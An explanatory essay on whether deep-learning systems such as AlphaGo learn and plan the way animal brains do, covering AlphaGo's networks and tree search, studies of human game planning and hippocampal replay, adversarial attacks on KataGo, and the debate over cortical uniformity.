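# Are deep-learning systems such as AlphaGo converging on the way animals learn?

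## What does it mean to say that AlphaGo learns as animals do?

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built it with deep learning, a method in which a large network of simple units learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. On 27 January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had long written about the dangers of AI, wrote on Facebook that day that the news suggested human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that "current algorithms are touching on keystone, foundational aspects of it".

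This is a claim about brains as much as about a program. If Yudkowsky was right, engineers and evolution had found related ways of learning. But he did not expect deep learning itself to be the final method, and he denied that every machine success was a sign of this convergence. Neither Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov nor self-driving cars had struck him as one. DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2016) also made a comparison with people in *AlphaGo*, the announcement on Google's research blog, where they described games as a testing ground for algorithms that tackle problems "in ways similar to humans".

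### How networks and brains learn, in outline

An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight (a number for the strength of one connection), adds up the results and passes on a single number. Engineers arrange these neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next, and "deep" means that there are many layers. AlphaGo's networks take in the board as a 19-by-19 image and output an assessment of it.

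At first the network's weights are arbitrary and its judgements are worthless. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the judgements improve. A learning rule determines each change. AlphaGo's networks use backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. This is one way of doing credit assignment, the general task of dividing credit or blame among connections.

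Training also needs a standard for judging the system's output. In supervised learning, the standard is a right answer. AlphaGo's first network trained on positions from human games, with the move the person had played as the answer. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a numerical reward for how things turned out and has to find good actions by trial and error. AlphaGo did this through self-play, playing against copies of itself with a reward for winning. A policy is a rule or network that says which action to take in a situation, and a value is the future reward expected from a situation. AlphaGo has a network for each. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that the policy network reduces the number of moves to consider, while the value network predicts how likely a position is to lead to a win. A tree search, which looks ahead along possible sequences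 of moves, uses both.

Brains also learn by changing the connections between their neurons, which are living cells. These connections, called synapses, grow stronger or weaker with experience. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, serves perception, planning and much else. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, help an animal select actions and learn which ones lead to reward. Cells in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the basal ganglia and parts of the cortex, and neuroscientists have tied it closely to learning from reward. In the Maclean's article *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, put the number of synapses in a brain at about a thousand trillion, roughly a million times the number of connections in the largest networks of 2016.

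### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky wrote a few quick paragraphs and no formal argument, but his reasoning comes apart into steps that one can dispute separately.

1. People who are very good at Go play it largely by intuition.
2. That intuition comes from the cortex, which has no special equipment for Go and gets there by a general method of learning.
3. A deep network has now acquired something like the same intuition, and networks of the same broad kind had already learned other tasks.
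4. So the network's method and the cortex's method may be akin.

People who know the game agree on the first step. In *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's company blog, Hassabis (2016) wrote that people play Go mainly "through intuition and feel". Hinton told Maclean's that skilled players "just sort of see" where a stone should go, but also do a good deal of deliberate reasoning, which they call reading. Yudkowsky supported the second step by pointing to the success of human masters. Go has so many possible moves that the search methods of chess programs had failed on it, yet people play it well with a brain that did not evolve for it. The third step rests on AlphaGo and on an earlier DeepMind system, in which a single network design learned to play dozens of old Atari video games. Hinton agreed with this step too, saying that earlier Go programs had lacked intuition and that the networks supplied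 it.

Step 4 is an inference to the most likely explanation, not a logical deduction from the other steps. It relies on an assumption Yudkowsky didn't state, that few methods can produce broad, intuitive skill of this kind. If many methods could, the fact that two systems both have the skill would be only weak evidence that they share a method.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Members of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded, discussed his post in a thread titled *AlphaGo*. One of them objected that the argument proves too much. When programs first beat professionals at checkers and chess, people thought that searching through large numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence. Anyone could have argued then that Go players use the same cortical algorithm as chess players, so mastering Go should only take better engineering. Yet Go programs stayed weak for years.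 The commenter then applied the same reasoning to later Go programs that reached the level of strong amateurs by randomly sampling possible games. Professionals use the same cortical algorithm as amateurs, but those programs still could not beat professionals.

The objector could grant the first two steps and still make this point, because it challenges step 4 and the assumption behind it. Chess had already shown that a machine can reach the human level by a route that people do not take. Another participant in the thread answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that he was impressed by AlphaGo's methods, not its result. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions and scored them by rules that its programmers had written, and Kasparov plainly did neither. AlphaGo's networks got their judgement from examples, and DeepMind reported that even without any look-ahead they played as well as the best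 earlier search programs. This is a good answer, but the victory itself now counts for little. The argument depends instead on a claim about how AlphaGo learns, and checking that claim requires looking inside both the program and the brain.

The same commenter also objected that people can learn from a single example, from sparse guidance and in changing surroundings, while in 2016 nobody could get a network to do these things without a great deal of engineering for each task. On this view, board games are a small and unusual part of what people do, and perhaps fascinate us because they are so unlike everyday life. This objection bears mainly on step 3, because AlphaGo may have had something like a master's intuition about Go without the generality that made the cortex interesting. It also gives some direct evidence against step 4, since a large difference in how many examples two learners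 need is a reason to suspect that they learn by different methods.

The size of the difference is less clear than it sounds. A defender of Yudkowsky's view in the *AlphaGo* thread estimated that a 30-year-old professional with some 40,000 hours of experience has taken in between 100,000 and a million games, or 20 to 200 million positions. AlphaGo's database of human play held 160,000 games and 29 million positions. Others thought the human figure was too high, since even 100,000 games over ten years come to 27 a day. The comparison also leaves out repetition. Another participant reckoned that AlphaGo's first network went over each position in the database nearly 200 times, and that the program then played more than a million games against itself. By these estimates, AlphaGo and the professional studied similar numbers of human games, but AlphaGo needed many more passes through them. The critics'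 point about single examples went unanswered, though it is weaker now. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) already cited networks that drew on experience with related problems to learn a new concept from one example.

In another reply in the thread, the defender wrote that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most of the rest of cognition, and that vision takes up only about a tenth of the cortex. Networks had by then matched people on some visual tasks. If one kind of circuit handles vision, Go and everything else in the brain, then a kind of network that handles both vision and Go has begun to cover the same range of tasks. This supports step 2, and through it the generality that step 3 needs. The argument depends on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all areas of the cortex share one basic circuit, learning rule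 or computation. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this hypothesis with the rival view that much of the mind's machinery is innate.

The critic replied that a laptop also runs a spreadsheet and a video game on the same circuitry. Shared hardware doesn't settle whether the programs have anything in common. A later LessWrong commenter, replying to *How uniform is the neocortex*, goes further. The commenter largely accepts cortical uniformity and thinks deep networks are general too, but holds that the two use different algorithms. On this account, the cortex works by analysis by synthesis, which means it makes sense of its input by searching for a model that could have produced it. Whether or not this is right about the cortex, the position is coherent, because two general methods can still be different, and the reply from anatomy doesn't rule that out.

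### Four things that could converge

Two systems converge when they come to resemble each other, here in how they learn. But the critic's laptop shows that two things can be alike in one respect and quite unlike in another, so a claim of convergence has to specify the respect. The usual way to do this is to use the levels of description proposed by David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) argued that understanding the nervous system takes four "nearly independent levels of description". *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, by Marr and Poggio, gives the same list. The top level is the nature of the computation, which depends on the problem. Below it are the algorithms that carry out the computation, then the particular mechanisms an algorithm is committed to, and finally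 the hardware.

Most later writers use three levels, combining the last two. The computational level concerns what a system is for. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) defines it by asking what a neural system's function is and which outputs it should give for which inputs. The algorithmic level concerns the process that reaches the goal, and the implementation level concerns its physical form. Marr's term "computational" can mislead because it refers to the problem, while computation in the ordinary sense, meaning what a trained circuit does with its input at a given moment, belongs to the algorithmic level.

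Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, recommended these levels to their own field because its debates tend to make little progress, with each side arguing from a different frame of reference. The debate over AlphaGo has the same problem, and learning adds a complication because one can apply the levels either to training or to the network it produces. Hamrick and Mohamed applied them to the training of DeepMind's Atari player, where the algorithm is the learning algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that the levels yield only trivial answers about a trained network until someone has interpreted what its internal patterns stand for and what procedure it runs on them. For a system that learns, the algorithmic level therefore splits in two, so there are four things that could converge.

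- The problem solved. AlphaGo and a Go master both have to win at Go, but Go is a kind problem for a learner. The whole board is visible, the rules never change and every game ends in a clear result. One participant in the LessWrong thread noted that AlphaGo could simply finish a game and then assign the result to every position in it. An animal has to work out what led to a late and uncertain reward while it goes on acting. Another participant thought that people also feel regret over a particular kind of mistake, where AlphaGo gave every move in a lost game the same penalty.
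- The learning rule, by which experience changes the connections. Taken strictly, the claim that AlphaGo learns as animals do is a claim about this. Engineers wrote AlphaGo's rule and know it exactly, while the brain's is still a matter of research.
- The learned representations, which are the patterns of activity by which a brain area or a network layer encodes something. Some of the best-known likenesses are of this sort. Stanford University's *Deep learning comes full circle* recounts how the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins and his colleagues found in 2014 that a network trained to identify objects matched activity in the brain's visual circuits substantially better than any other model.
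- The physical machinery. Here the difference is plain. AlphaGo ran on 48 ordinary processors and eight graphics processors, by Scientific American's count, and Hinton guessed that it drew hundreds of kilowatts, against about 30 watts for the brain of Lee Sedol, the South Korean grandmaster whom it beat in March 2016.

Two systems can be alike in one respect without being alike in others. Deep Blue and Kasparov, for example, worked on the same problem but had little else in common. Similar representations don't establish a shared learning rule either. If a task leaves room for only one good way of encoding the input, two quite different rules could both produce that encoding, and the match would then reflect the task. Scientific American's *As Machines Get Smarter, Evidence Grows that They Learn Like Us* reports that networks behave much like brains on certain tasks, and that researchers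 take this to suggest "a basic correspondence" between the underlying learning algorithms. They may be right, but the similarity supports a shared rule only to the extent that other rules would have produced different results.

Marr's scheme has critics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some theorists want to separate the algorithm from the cognitive architecture on which it runs, and that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. A network's layers, for example, look like implementation when one studies training and like part of the algorithm when one studies what the trained network does. This ambiguity matters for AlphaGo because the layered design is one of the things engineers took from the brain.

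### Copying and independent arrival

A similarity between brains and networks adds very little evidence of convergence if engineers copied it from the brain. If the two arrived at it independently, it is probably a good solution, or at least one that the problem favours. Hassabis and three colleagues, all DeepMind researchers who also held university posts in neuroscience and psychology, document a great deal of copying. They trace several operations in convolutional networks (the type that AlphaGo uses, in which artificial neurons scan overlapping patches of an image) to recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of mammals. The networks' stacked layers replicate the hierarchical organisation of the cortex. Reinforcement learning grew out of research on animal conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts food or pain.

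AlphaGo and animals share layers and reward-driven learning because AlphaGo's designers copied both features from animals. The copying still has some value as evidence, because Hassabis and colleagues treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", so a feature that has survived in their systems has at least proved useful. But its survival does not show that someone who had never looked at a brain would have arrived at the same feature, and we would want to know that before concluding that intelligence has only a few possible foundations.

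In the more telling case, which the same article calls validation, researchers already have an algorithm and later discover it in the brain. The article treats this as strong support for the algorithm's place in a general intelligence. Sorting AlphaGo's parts by origin gives a rough idea of for which ones such a discovery would count as evidence.

| Part of AlphaGo | Where it came from | Weight of finding the same thing in the brain |
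|---|---|---|
| Layered convolutional networks | Recordings from the visual cortex | Small, since designers copied the likeness |
| Reinforcement learning | Research on animal conditioning | Small for the general scheme, larger for details that nobody copied |
| Backpropagation | The mathematics of reducing error | Large |
| Tree search | Earlier game-playing programs | Large |
| What the trained layers encode | AlphaGo's own training | Large, with a discount for the copied layers |

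*sciam blog article* (Smigrodzki, 2016), a message sent to a futurist mailing list in March 2016, doubts that there was much copying. It claims that neuroscience has directly driven hardly any advances in AI, and that researchers search among possible designs with only vague inspiration from biology. If that is right, the likenesses count for more, because evolution and researchers reached them almost independently. Hassabis and colleagues had an interest in the opposite conclusion, since their article argues for more neuroscience in AI. But they name the experiments and the algorithms that followed from them, while Smigrodzki names none, and their account is better supported on layers and reinforcement learning. They credit backpropagation to the research groups that developed it, not to any observation of a brain, so if the cortex were found to use something like it, the likeness would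 be much harder to explain by copying.

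## How does AlphaGo learn and plan, and do people plan that way?

AlphaGo learned only part of what makes it strong. Its two networks acquired their judgement through training, but programmers wrote the tree search that uses them, and the search follows the exact rules of Go. Comparing AlphaGo with a human player therefore requires comparing the networks with intuition and the search with deliberate thought, and the two comparisons may give different answers.

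### Why Go needs judgement

A Go player has about 250 moves to choose from at a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. The neuroscientist Christof Koch calculates in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* that this makes about 10³⁶⁰ possible lines of play, against 10¹²³ for chess. No program can follow them all to the end, so a Go program has to ignore most moves and stop following most lines early. To stop early, it must be able to judge an unfinished position.

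Chess programmers could write such a judgement down. The computer scientist Nielsen recounts in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that Deep Blue combined more than 8,000 factors, refining simple rules such as a rook being worth five pawns. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on the patterns they form. Strong players say that a position has "good shape", but for decades programmers failed to turn this into a formula. From 2006 they made some progress with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out many partly random games from it.

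### Training the two networks

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from human games. According to *AlphaGo*, the trained network predicted the human move 57% of the time, up from a previous record of 44%. A perfect score is impossible because two masters will often choose different moves in the same position.

Imitation alone could at best have copied human play, so DeepMind next trained the network through self-play. This training made the winning side's moves more probable and the losing side's moves less probable. A single game is poor evidence about any one move, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins. The improved network beat the original in 80% of their games. Nielsen estimates that, without any search, it played at the level of a human amateur.

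DeepMind trained the value network last. When trained on the human games, the network memorised who had won each game instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the 30 million positions held only about 160,000 separate outcomes. DeepMind solved this by having the policy network play itself and collecting 30 million positions, each from a different game. The resulting network estimates the chance of winning, not the margin. As Koch points out in Scientific American, AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty, which few people would do.

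### How the search chooses a move

The search builds a tree, one simulation at a time, with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. Each simulation starts at the root and follows the most promising branch at every position, for both players, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds this position and evaluates it. In the 2016 version, the evaluation combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. The program then uses the evaluation to update its record of every move along the path.

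Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, list three numbers that the search stores for each move: P, N and Q. The program combines them into a score and follows the move with the highest one:

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

- Q is the average of all the evaluations that simulations have returned after this move.
- P is the probability that the policy network gave the move before the search began.
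- N is the number of simulations that have already gone through the move.
- T is the total number of simulations that have gone through any of the moves available in the position.
- c is a constant, which the programmers set, for how much weight exploration gets.

Q is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has explored little. A move's bonus shrinks as simulations go through that move and slowly recovers as they go through others.

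Suppose a position offers three moves, c is 1, and Q runs from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. After 25 simulations, √T is 5 and the record might look like this.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 17 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 5 / 18 = 0.17 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.3 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 5 / 8 = 0.19 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 × 5 / 2 = 0.25 | 0.70 |

The next simulation goes to B, although the policy network gave A a higher probability. Suppose it returns a low evaluation of 0.39. B's average drops to 0.53 and its score to 0.700, while C's bonus has risen, bringing its score to 0.705. The search now tries C, even though C has the lowest P and the lowest Q, because one simulation is too little evidence to dismiss it. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move that the most simulations went through. This is safer than playing the move with the highest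 average, which may come from a few lucky simulations.

The rule makes the search depend heavily on the policy network. With c at 1, a move with a P of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.04 after 1,600 simulations have gone elsewhere, so the search may never look at it. Something similar seems to have happened in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, when the policy network had not directed the search toward Lee's 78th move. AlphaGo then played badly and lost.

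It was the program's only loss in the five games. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Running on a single machine, it had also won 499 of 500 games against the best other Go programs. *AlphaGo* describes its search as "much more human-like than previous approaches" and says Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions. This shows that AlphaGo is closer to people than Deep Blue was, but it doesn't show how close.

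### What AlphaGo Zero left out

In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It also dropped the quick playouts and replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The program still had the rules, so it could always determine which moves were legal and who had won a finished game.

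*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes the training loop. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, with a full search at every move. The search yields a new probability π for each move, based on its share of the simulations. If 70% of them went through a move, its π is 0.7 in the simplest setting. The program draws its move at random from these probabilities, which keeps the games varied. At the end it records the result z, which is +1 for a position whose player went on to win and −1 for one whose player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce this loss:

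loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the network's prediction of the winner. The second, the cross-entropy, is the sum of −π log p over all the moves, and is smallest when p matches π. The last is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages memorising, and k scales this penalty.

In the earlier example, the network gave the three moves p values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a full search sends 25%, 70% and 5% of its simulations to them, the cross-entropy is 1.09. It would be 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's percentages, so training shifts the network towards move B. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64, and training raises v for positions like this one.

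The search can supply training targets because it has explored where the network's first guesses lead. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, describes the search as a teacher for the network. The next time a similar position comes up, the network makes a better first guess, so the search gets further, and its results become the targets for another round. The winners of the finished games keep this process from becoming circular, because the rules determine who won, not the network.

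According to Rose-Hulman, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations and about 0.4 seconds for each move. After that training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

This result helps to separate convergence from copying. AlphaGo's first network was trained to imitate people, so any likeness between its moves and theirs was partly copied. AlphaGo Zero had nobody to imitate, so where its judgement agrees with a master's, the cause must be the game itself or some similarity in how the two learn. People may also improve in a way that resembles its training, since a player who has worked out a position slowly may see the answer at once the next time. The most detailed evidence on whether people improve at games this way comes from a game much simpler than Go.

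### How people look ahead

Psychologists have found it hard to predict the moves of individual chess players. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), the cognitive scientists van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues chose an easier game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. People can learn it in a minute, but it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room for thinking ahead.

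The researchers' model of a human player borrows from game-playing programs. It scores a position by counting features of the board and weighting each one. It then builds a tree of possible moves, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look poor. To make the model err as people do, the researchers added random noise to the scores and a chance of overlooking a feature, to represent lapses of attention.

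In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. Thirty observers who tried to tell its moves from human ones were right only 55% of the time. When the researchers tracked the eyes of ten players, the players' gaze tended to fall on the squares the model's search visited, with an average correlation of 0.54. The researchers also tested 22 alternative models and concluded that they could not predict people's choices well without a tree search. Hassabis and colleagues use the term "validation" for finding in the brain an algorithm that programmers already had. The evidence here is behavioural, though, and the neurons could be doing something else that leads to similar moves.

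The same study measured what changes with practice. Thirty people played against the computer in five sessions, and their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by an average of 90 points. In the study's model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46, while evaluation of positions got slightly worse. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, improved through better judgement in its network. Its search used the same 1,600 simulations per move throughout training.

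This counts only mildly against the parallel. The researchers also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile version who had each played at least 100 games, and these users did get better at evaluating positions as well as planning more deeply. They had started with poorer judgement than the laboratory group, so they had more room to improve. Playing a hundred games of four-in-a-row is also very different from playing Go for decades. One line of chess research attributes masters' skill to better pattern recognition, and the stronger four-in-a-row players were likewise better at memorising and reconstructing positions.

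For individual players, the model fits best with a planning depth of 4 to 6 moves. This is more than the players reported, and van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking it as the number of moves a person plans in detail. Noise in the model builds up along each line, so its later moves are only a loose plan. The model also stops searching at random points, often after its choice will no longer change. Still, the measure seems to track thinking, since the estimated depth rose with the time limit when the team varied it between 5, 10 and 20 seconds a move. The players did not play better with more time, apparently because they also overlooked more.

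People who are new to a game look ahead much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 302 people played 1,808 matches across 41 of the games, including tic-tac-toe. The study compared three models of how people chose their moves. One looks one move ahead and scores each move only by whether it brings a win closer or blocks the opponent, another searches about five moves deep, and the third plays at random. The one-move model predicted people's moves best in 37 of the 41 games. The deeper search did about as well towards the end of a match, perhaps because few moves were left to consider.

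The same researchers asked 238 other people to judge from the rules alone how a game was likely to turn out. The one-step model, which simulates about six complete games, accounted for 81% of the variation in these beginners' answers. A Monte Carlo tree search of the kind that game programs use accounted for 60%, although it evaluates almost 10,000 times as many positions. The games were all variations on getting pieces in a row, and the researchers leave open whether the finding extends to Go or chess.

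How far ahead people plan also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports on puzzles in which people had to collect gems and needed to plan between one and eight steps ahead. At each of the eight levels, their first plans best matched a model that planned exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in its training games, whether the move was obvious or difficult.

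### Signs of look-ahead in the brain

Researchers use models of this kind to infer a search from people's choices. Recordings from animals' brains measure the process more directly. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, serves memory and navigation, and many of its cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. By recording enough of these cells, researchers can work out where the animal is. When a rat stands still, the cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay, though the path can also lead to a place where the rat has yet to go.

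*Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks* describes a study in which rats moved around a maze 2 metres square with 36 possible reward sites. The reward appeared alternately at a fixed home site and at a random one. The experimenters recorded 250 cells at once, and from these they could reconstruct paths to the home site while the rat was still resting elsewhere.

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) used an artificial network to study whether such sequences could help an animal choose its path. The network has 100 units and moves around a maze of 4 by 4 squares. It first has to find a hidden reward, then return to it from new starting points as often as possible within 20 seconds. Instead of taking a step, the network can simulate a path of up to eight steps, called a rollout. It draws the steps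 from its own policy and predicts their results with a learned model of the maze. The researchers set a rollout to take 120 milliseconds and a real step to take 400, so the network had to learn when a rollout was worth the time.

After 8 million practice episodes, the network used about 30% of its turns for rollouts, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just started from a new place. The researchers gave the same task to 94 people, who also paused longer at those moments. Across individual decisions, the correlation between people's thinking time and the network's tendency to do a rollout was 0.19. It fell to 0.07 when the researchers controlled for distance to the goal, so much of the agreement comes from longer routes taking more planning. People also learned the task very differently from the network, because they understood it from written instructions.

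When a rollout reached the goal, the network became more likely to take that rollout's first step, and when it missed, less likely. The team then reanalysed 37 recording sessions from rats in a similar maze and found much the same pattern. A rat's next move matched the first step of a replay more often when that replay had reached the home site without crossing a wall. When a rat produced several replays in a row, later ones were more likely to reach the goal. Neither effect appeared in trials where the rat could not know where the reward was.

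These results fit the idea that rats plan by replay, but they don't establish it. A rat that already meant to go home might replay the route it had in mind, and nobody can read its intentions directly to rule this out. Unlike people, the rats also didn't pause longer when they were further from the goal. Jensen and colleagues suggest that delays built into the experiment let the rats plan without losing time. The evidence for convergence lies in the effects on behaviour, because the team designed the rollouts to look like replay but didn't build in those effects.

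Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence in people. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, rapid replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, replay instead favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past, which the researchers interpret as a way of preserving memories. Replay therefore seems to have at least two functions, planning and preserving memories, and only planning is like a tree search.

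### Which parts of AlphaGo have a counterpart?

The policy network has the clearest human counterpart, the fast intuition of a skilled player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that without search, KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaGo Zero, plays about as well as a top-100 European player. A single pass through a network is evidently enough to play Go very well, which makes it more believable that masters simply see a good move, as Hinton said. The value network has a plausible counterpart too, because the successful models of human players all need a way to judge a position quickly without playing it out.

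The general case for look-ahead is good. AlphaGo, the four-in-a-row players and perhaps the rats all seem to use intuition to pick a few promising lines, then revise their first inclination based on what they find. AlphaGo and Jensen's network do this without changing their weights. The brain might work the same way, with replay altering activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning, faster than synapses there could change.

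At Jensen's 120 milliseconds per rollout, a person would need more than three minutes to do 1,600 rollouts one after another, while AlphaGo Zero needs 0.4 seconds. The person's rollouts would also be far less exact. AlphaGo's simulations never break a rule or lose track of a stone, and the program counts the results without error. The model of four-in-a-row players fits people only because it includes noise and oversights. Even the rats' replays sometimes passed through walls, though less often than chance would predict. Animals also have to learn how their world works before they can simulate it. AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules, although DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model.

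There is no good evidence that people carry out hundreds of separate simulations for a move. *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024) notes that the search model of expert four-in-a-row players runs for an average of 636 steps per move, which is not so far from 1,600. But a step in that model only extends one line by one move, and many of the steps make no difference to the choice. The figure is also the setting at which the model best reproduces people's moves. If a player recognises a winning pattern at a glance, a model without that pattern can only match the move by searching for it, and will search for longer than the player did.

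The remaining similarities between AlphaGo and people are all in computation, so they are weak evidence of a shared learning rule. Programmers also wrote AlphaGo's search by hand, so that part of the system involved no learning to compare.

### Positions that amateurs handle and programs don't

A network that chooses the same moves as a master may not have learned the same things about the game. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The program had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could get the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, and it practised against fixed copies of KataGo. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained a new opponent.

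The new attacker draws KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even with 10 million simulations a move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its method and can beat several of the top programs with it, without help from a computer.

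KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, at 4,096 simulations a move. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, but another attacker, which used a larger ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo now had 65,536 simulations a move. These rates are lower than the original ones, so the extra training helped, but KataGo seems to have learned more about particular rings than about rings in general. According to the paper, all of the positions are easy for a human to play correctly.

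In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A person who knows this can count the empty points around a group of any shape, including a ring they have never seen. KataGo's network gets the same answer in the positions that usually come up in self-play, but it apparently uses another method that fails on rings. Self-play is unlikely to expose the fault, because both sides have it and neither plays to exploit it. More search does not fix it either, presumably because the search uses the same faulty network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

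KataGo judges almost every position that arises in normal play better than a master does, so the ring attack does not show that it has no real understanding of Go. But it generalises from those positions differently from people, and it can fail where a weak amateur would see the danger. Nielsen had warned in 2016 that people use "intuition" for many different mental abilities, and that tiny changes to a picture could make an image-recognition network misclassify it. The ring attack revealed a similar weakness in KataGo. Masters might well have blind spots that could be exploited just as reliably, but nobody can search for them in the same way. The attacker practised at length against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats, whereas a person would become suspicious after a few losses.

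## Do different brain regions process information in the same way?

The second step of Yudkowsky's argument attributes a Go master's intuition to a general method of learning in the cortex. If the cortex is instead a collection of specialised devices, a few of which happen to suit Go, then AlphaGo resembles at most a small part of the brain, even if it judges positions as the master does. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1970s about which account is right.

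### One circuit or many

The cortex looks much the same almost everywhere. It is a sheet a few dozen neurons deep, in about six layers, and the same main types of neuron turn up in the same layers whether an area serves vision, hearing or movement. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole sheet repeats one basic unit. On this view, the visual cortex processes vision because its input comes from the eyes, and it might have developed a different function with other input. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain theorist, popularized the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, which introduced it to many AI researchers.

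Jacob Cannell took the idea further in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), proposing that the brain learns all of its significant mental algorithms during life. In his account, only the learning and reward systems, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate.

One of Cannell's reasons is the size of the genome. In a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer, genes can specify every connection. The human primary visual cortex alone has about 200 million neurons, and evolution had to build it with roughly the same amount of genetic code, so Cannell infers that it repeats a simple pattern. This is a good reason to doubt that genes specify the detailed wiring for, say, recognising faces, but a weaker reason to expect a single learning rule. A rule takes far less information to specify than the wiring it produces, so a genome with room for one may well have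 room for several.

Cannell was arguing against evolved modularity, a view that the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular. This view treats the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each of which solved a particular problem for our ancestors, such as finding food or watching for predators. It holds that learning mostly adjusts programs that evolution has already supplied.

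A reader replied to Cannell with the main evidence for modules. The same areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and often across species. Damage to one area can cause a very specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, and people often recover only in part. Some mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. Cannell answered that damage to a circuit also destroys whatever it has learned, so a general learner would suffer specific disabilities too. He expects animals with small brains and short lives to rely more on innate circuits, many of which lie below the cortex, because they gain less from learning.

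The regular layout doesn't help much in deciding between the two views either. Fibres from the eyes lead to the same place in every brain, so even a general-purpose cortex would always become visual there. To learn more, an experimenter has to change an area's input and see what the area becomes.

### Three things that areas could share

The conclusions we can draw from such an experiment depend on what "uniform" means. *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016) records a discussion of whether the brain might do most of its important work with a few basic algorithms. Karnofsky was executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and Marblestone was a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who advised it. Marblestone replied that the answer depends on what one means by an algorithm, and distinguished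 three things that all areas of the cortex might share.

- A common computation. All areas would process their input in the same way from moment to moment, so the visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex would run the same procedure on different data.
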